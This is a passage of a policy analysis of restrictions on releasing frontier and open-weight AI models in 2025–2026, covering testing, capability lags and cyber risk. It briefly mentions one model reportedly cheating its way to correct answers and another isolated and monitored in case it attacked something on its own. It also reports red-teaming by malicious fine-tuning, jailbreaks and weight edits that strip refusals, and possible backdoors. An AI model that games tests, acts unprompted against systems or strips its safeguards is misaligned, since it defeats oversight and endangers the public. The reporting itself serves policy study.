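Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement called *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing about the dangers he feared because it would not stop terrorists or hostile governments from using them.

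His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the model is open, and the worst model might be trained in secret and given only to an army. His second fear was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models wouldn't behave as intended. He thought open models could be riskier in these cases because developers can't easily monitor or recall them.

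Anthropic asked the government for three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disputed its claims about safety. For example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

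Amodei's distinction between banning a category and testing each model is real, but it leaves out what should happen when an open model fails. A rule that stops the developer from publishing that model would ban its open release. As under SB 1047, the same model might pass as a hosted product but fail as a download, because users could remove its safeguards. Blocking the download may be correct if the danger is real, but it would still help Anthropic commercially, whatever Amodei's motives.

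He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without Chinese cooperation, an American testing law could stop Meta but not Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model. His chip proposal is meant to reduce that problem by making such models harder to train in China. It also conflicts with the interests of Nvidia, which had lobbied for months to sell its H200 chips there and won permission in December 2025.

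### Testing an open model for the worst case

OpenAI had already shown one way to test an open model before release. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, a team led by Eric Wallace tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by retraining it, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. Outsiders might retrain the model for harm, so the team wanted to do it first and measure the result.

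The team trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests and then to get better at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web, and rewarded good answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that other developers had already published.

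The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it without any special training. A malicious user could have narrowed the gap further by retraining those models too. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

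This is much better evidence than the predictions about GPT-2 and LLaMA, because it measures what the model can do after someone has removed the safeguards. It also applies the marginal-risk method before release, when the result can still change the decision. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI tested its own product and had an interest in passing.

The result holds only for a limited time, however, because attackers can apply better tools or training methods to the same weights years later. The tests also measured answers and exercises, not real attacks. And gpt-oss passed partly because it was weaker than o3. A model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking at its full capability, would fail. The study therefore supports publishing one model from 2025, gpt-oss, and gives developers a way to identify later models they shouldn't publish.

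### The displacement argument

Opponents of limits often argue that restrictions on American open models would only send users to Chinese ones. Users would get much the same abilities, they say, but the United States would lose its influence over how the models behave. By 2026 there was good evidence that American companies were willing to use Chinese models.

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The investigation found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that no American open model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). In a column for Lawfare, Uren (2026) highlighted the report's figure for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests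 to many different models. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

The 60% figure is not the open models' share of all American use, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch often, while many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also leaves out everyone who runs a model on private machines, and the committees thought these users could make the total much larger than billing records suggest. In his letter to Lutnick, Cotton (2026) cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but he did not explain how anyone had counted them.

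The committees' three case studies reveal more about companies' motives. Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support and told investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

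These companies turned to Chinese models although no American law limited open weights. The best American developers had decided for commercial or safety reasons not to publish their strongest models, and those that did publish, such as Meta and Nvidia, had fallen behind. Avoiding new restrictions won't close this gap, although adding one could widen it. The committees seem to have recognised this, because they proposed a national programme to support American open models with public computing, shared testing facilities and government orders. They also suggested giving developers of open models lawful access to American frontier models for training, which Uren expected OpenAI and Anthropic to hate.

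The argument also depends on how bad it is for Americans to use Chinese models. The chairmen compared the situation to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap telephone equipment spread through American networks before Congress paid billions to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines without a connection to its maker, and replacing it is usually much easier than replacing a telephone mast. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

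Hidden flaws are harder to dismiss. Cotton cited research suggesting that Chinese models write less secure code when the user is American, and he warned that checks give only limited assurance against backdoors. Uren found the committees' account of these risks vague and thought companies should be careful with any model. DoorDash told investigators that it treats all model output as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. Both precautions are sensible, but checking the files for changes can't reveal a flaw that the developer put there.

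For dangers such as biological weapons, the usual reply to the displacement argument is that nobody can recall a published model, whoever made it. A model that can guide someone through making a virus is just as dangerous if an American company publishes it as if a Chinese company does. The possibility of a Chinese release is therefore a reason to seek an agreement with China rather than to publish first.

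Each side is right about different models. If an American company publishes a model no more capable than Kimi K3, it adds little danger, since anyone could download Kimi K3 instead, and it may win back users. If the model is much more capable, the displacement argument fails, because there is no Chinese equivalent for users to switch to. The Biden administration had reasoned the same way when it exempted weaker closed models from its AI Diffusion Rule. The joint British and American test suggests that in July Kimi K3 was still far behind the strongest closed models at hacking. Until Chinese developers closed that gap, a limit could apply to models within it without driving users to a Chinese equivalent.

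Five Democratic senators made a related argument about closed models in a letter to Trump on 4 August. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives seemed cheaper and more predictable, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. They proposed a law making tests permanent for the most advanced American models. An unexpected ban like the one on Fable 5 may well drive away more customers than a stable rule would.

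### The August exemption and what followed

The campaign got much of what it wanted within two weeks. On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for the voluntary reviews that Trump had ordered in June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

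No official text confirms this, because the White House did not publish the framework. The reports rely on unnamed sources and differ in emphasis. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* presented the decision as an exemption for Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering American companies' models. Both could be true if the framework leaves out all open models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, added that officials were still considering whether to include open models later.

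The exemption changed very little for Chinese developers. The reviews are voluntary, and a company in Beijing has no reason to hand its model to the NSA. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption created an odd incentive for American developers, because a company is expected to submit a powerful model for review if it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, but not if it plans to publish the model, which can't be undone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

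The exemption was a defeat for Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. Officials could still act against Chinese models through the blacklist, purchasing rules or security warnings. But according to the New York Times, the administration put the harsher options aside after the industry protested and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

Since then the government has mainly restricted its own use of Chinese models. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Garbarino and Moolenaar recommended in November extending the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such bans could protect an agency from a hidden flaw in a model and give American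 developers some guaranteed customers, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved closer to Amodei's first request by issuing an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues also found that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 deliveries. If the new rule works, Moonshot and other Chinese developers will find it harder to train models such as the next Kimi, but Americans will still be free to download them.

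## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Six of the restrictions lasted anywhere from one week to nearly nine months, and OpenAI still keeps part of one in force.

| Model | Who imposed the limit | Harm feared | What they withheld, and from whom | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | Fake news, impersonation, spam | The full model's weights, from everyone except research partners | Nearly nine months | OpenAI published the weights, about two and a half months after two students published a replica |
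| LLaMA (2023) | Meta | Misuse by the public | The weights, from anyone Meta had not approved | One week | Someone leaked the weights |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | Customers building exploits | The whole model, from everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | 63 days | Anthropic released a public successor with safeguards |
| Fable 5 (2026) | US Commerce Department | Hacking with the help of a jailbreak | The whole model, formally from foreigners and in practice from everyone | 19 days | The department lifted its order |
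| GPT-5.6 (2026) | OpenAI, at officials' request | Probably hacking | The whole model, from everyone except a few partners | 13 days | Officials approved a broad launch |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI | Attacks by the model itself, and hacking by customers | Internal work that broke new security rules, then exploit skills from ordinary users | Under four weeks before release; the limit on exploits continues | OpenAI released a restricted version |

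Outsiders undercut both limits on downloads, first by copying GPT-2 and then by leaking LLaMA. The four limits of 2026 applied to hosted models, and each ended or eased only when the developer or the government decided it should.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

A restriction on one model loses most of its value once people can download another that does the same things. The usual lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction can be useful.

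In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

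The words "not significantly better" make a large difference to the measured lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

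Epoch AI also thought its estimate of the lag might be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The index omits models without enough public scores, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The measured lag could therefore shrink just because companies were withholding more of their strongest models.

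An average also hides some long waits. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was only three months. Yet open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test called WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

For hacking, the better evidence is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, giving each five attempts at 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest would normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4-Pro matched one five months older.

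AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including the 32-step one that Mythos Preview had completed. In these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. From these results AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The range understates how far V4-Pro trailed, since it did worse in the 32-step attack than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

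AISI placed less weight on the long simulations because it had only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It thought GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of a model from the previous December, a lag of six months.

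### How much time Anthropic bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Based on AISI's figures, which put the lag at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. AISI cautioned that these figures might not predict how soon open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Other forecasts were similar or slower. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models 6 to 12 months after June.

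In July there was still no equivalent. According to CAISI, Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward working exploits. The Decoder reported an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It released the weights at the end of the month, early in the predicted period.

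Anthropic had been preparing for the arrival of models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview, and it regarded GLM-5.3 as such a model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that "those models have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be due to chance.

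Other testers were less impressed by GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that it was the best open-weight model at hacking but only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release dates those closed models to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had found for an open-weight model. Models can also memorise published code, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

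By December, one open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-building, but it still trailed on a broader measure. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued for safety tests on open models, ran the more alarming test. But the result was also awkward for Anthropic, because it meant the head start it had promised defenders was already over. As of 26 November, Epoch AI had not published a newer measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

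The time that the restriction bought depends on which later model counts as a substitute.

| Possible substitute | Available from | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a hosted model that equalled an early Mythos Preview in AISI's 32-step attack | 23 April | 16 |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own hosted successor | 9 June | 63 |
| GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and alter | About 28 August | About 143 |

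An attacker with a reliable jailbreak might have been satisfied with GPT-5.5, although Epoch AI rated it well below Mythos Preview at building exploits. But anyone who wanted no monitoring and no refusals had to wait for GLM-5.3, so the restriction delayed them by nearly five months, or longer if GLM-5.3 is weaker than Anthropic's test suggests.

By the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared, open-source maintainers were known to have fixed only about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

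A repair does not protect users until they receive it. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they ship an update, so attackers can see where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections in Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a malicious website. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws in Chrome. It combined them into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention, according to Kumari. A sensible measure of the time gained would therefore count installed updates.

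The two limits that officials sought allowed far less time for repairs. In Anthropic's programme, serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to fix on average, so the 13 days of GPT-5.6's preview were barely enough to fix one.

### Why a lack of harm proves little

If a developer withholds a model for four months and nothing terrible happens, the developer can claim that the restriction worked, and its critics can claim that there was never much danger. Both explanations predict the same outcome, so the outcome isn't evidence for one over the other.

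Reports of misuse become more informative once the limit has ended or everyone can get an equivalent model. Harm should then rise if the danger was real, and change little if critics were right. GLM-5.3's release was such a test, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, tried to judge the result early. A few weeks before his post of 30 October, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have happened.

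Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, credited the people who had warned about open models with making, in effect, a useful and falsifiable prediction that these models would soon do serious damage of a kind not seen before AI.

A week of serious security failures then led specialists to call the month "Black October". The worst involved PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites reportedly use. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a server. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, describes a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls in the United States and Asia. Attempted attacks were widespread, but far fewer break-ins were confirmed.

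Open models were probably not to blame for this. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, defenders had found the flaws, one group with OpenAI's models and another with Google's in-house models. Somebody leaked the details before a fix was ready. Cloudflare's chief executive claimed that attempted attacks then rose from thousands to millions. Investigators saw signs that the firewall attackers had used AI tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. When Hacktron tried to adapt the exploit to a new target, frontier models succeeded in hours, while the open models it tested failed.

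Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for a period when the whole industry would have to make costly changes to how it maintains software. His doubt about the word shows a weakness in the test. A prediction of "disaster" or "severe" fallout has no number or date attached, so each side can decide afterwards whether October was bad enough to count.

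Misuse reports have another bias, which tends to make open models look safer than they are in comparisons with hosted ones. A company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask for and publish the worst cases. Nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model, so an attacker who uses GLM-5.3 on a rented machine may never be counted.

The rate of repair is a different kind of evidence, because it helps show whether a restriction worked as intended. Project Glasswing was meant to reduce the number of flaws before attackers had a similar model, but most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed at the end of August. If maintainers had fixed nearly all of them by then and little harm followed, the restriction would deserve some credit. As it is, if serious attacks on that software remain rare through 2027, a more likely explanation than the restriction is that the flaws were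 harder to exploit than people feared, or that criminals had easier ways to make money. This inference is weaker for browsers and operating systems, whose owners fixed many flaws.

Independent replication can show whether a danger is real before anyone is harmed. AISI's tests, for example, confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete a long attack on a simulated network. Replication can also show that a restriction is pointless, if outsiders get the same results from a model that is already public. One finding does not imply the other. OpenGPT-2 showed that two students could copy GPT-2, but not whether the text would deceive voters or enrich spammers.

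### Whether anyone published the tests

Anthropic published the most evidence at the time of its decision. It released its test results for Mythos Preview with the restriction, and outsiders could argue about them within days. OpenAI published most of its research on GPT-2's misuse six to nine months after restricting the model. It also restricted Astra before it had firm results, but published its findings within four weeks. Meta published LLaMA's scores on ordinary tasks, but the senators who wrote to the company saw little sign that it had assessed misuse.

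The government's part in the cases is the least publicly documented. The Commerce Department did not publish its evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and officials released no test results to explain why OpenAI should delay GPT-5.6. They had some reason for secrecy, because a description of a jailbreak can help people use it, but a test score gives an attacker almost nothing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's results on two hacking tests when it delayed releasing the weights. Officials could have published at least as much.

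### Who could check or appeal

No independent body could overrule the developers on who got access. A researcher whom Meta turned down for LLaMA could not appeal to anyone else, and neither could a bank that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing. The Fable 5 order was the harshest of the six measures, but it was also the only one anyone challenged in court. Congress had left very narrow grounds for such a challenge.

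Outsiders had more success in checking the developers' claims than in changing their decisions. Universities studied GPT-2 before its full release, and AISI tested both Mythos Preview and Astra. The Astra test was the most useful because AISI's result was less reassuring than OpenAI's and became public. But no outside tester had a say in who received the models.

### Whether the measure matched the fear

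OpenAI's limit on GPT-2 suited the risk the company feared, which was that strangers would produce misleading text in bulk. For a while, it stopped strangers who could not train a copy themselves. Meta had a similar fear about LLaMA but sent the weights to every approved applicant, so one dishonest or careless recipient was enough to defeat the restriction. Hosting the model instead would have addressed the fear much better, though it would have prevented some research.

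The restrictions differ in how well they matched the risk that prompted them. Anthropic worried that customers would use Mythos Preview to build exploits, so it restricted which customers could use the model. OpenAI isolated and monitored Astra in case the model itself attacked something, and limited its exploit skills in case customers used it for attacks. The order on Fable 5 was the worst match, because it imposed a rule about nationality in response to a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot judge the match for GPT-5.6, because officials never explained what they expected to be safer after 13 days.

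Z.ai shared Anthropic's fear but chose a much weaker measure, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai used the time to run safety tests with vetted security partners. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

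Those protections could not last long after publication. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work. The two weeks may have helped the partners find some flaws in their own software but did little to stop an attacker willing to wait until September.

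The US government's voluntary review reportedly exempts open models, which leaves a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called this gap a "governance blind spot".

A restriction can also target the right people but end too soon. A few weeks may be enough to retrain a faulty filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but repairing the backlog of open-source flaws could take years at the 2026 pace.
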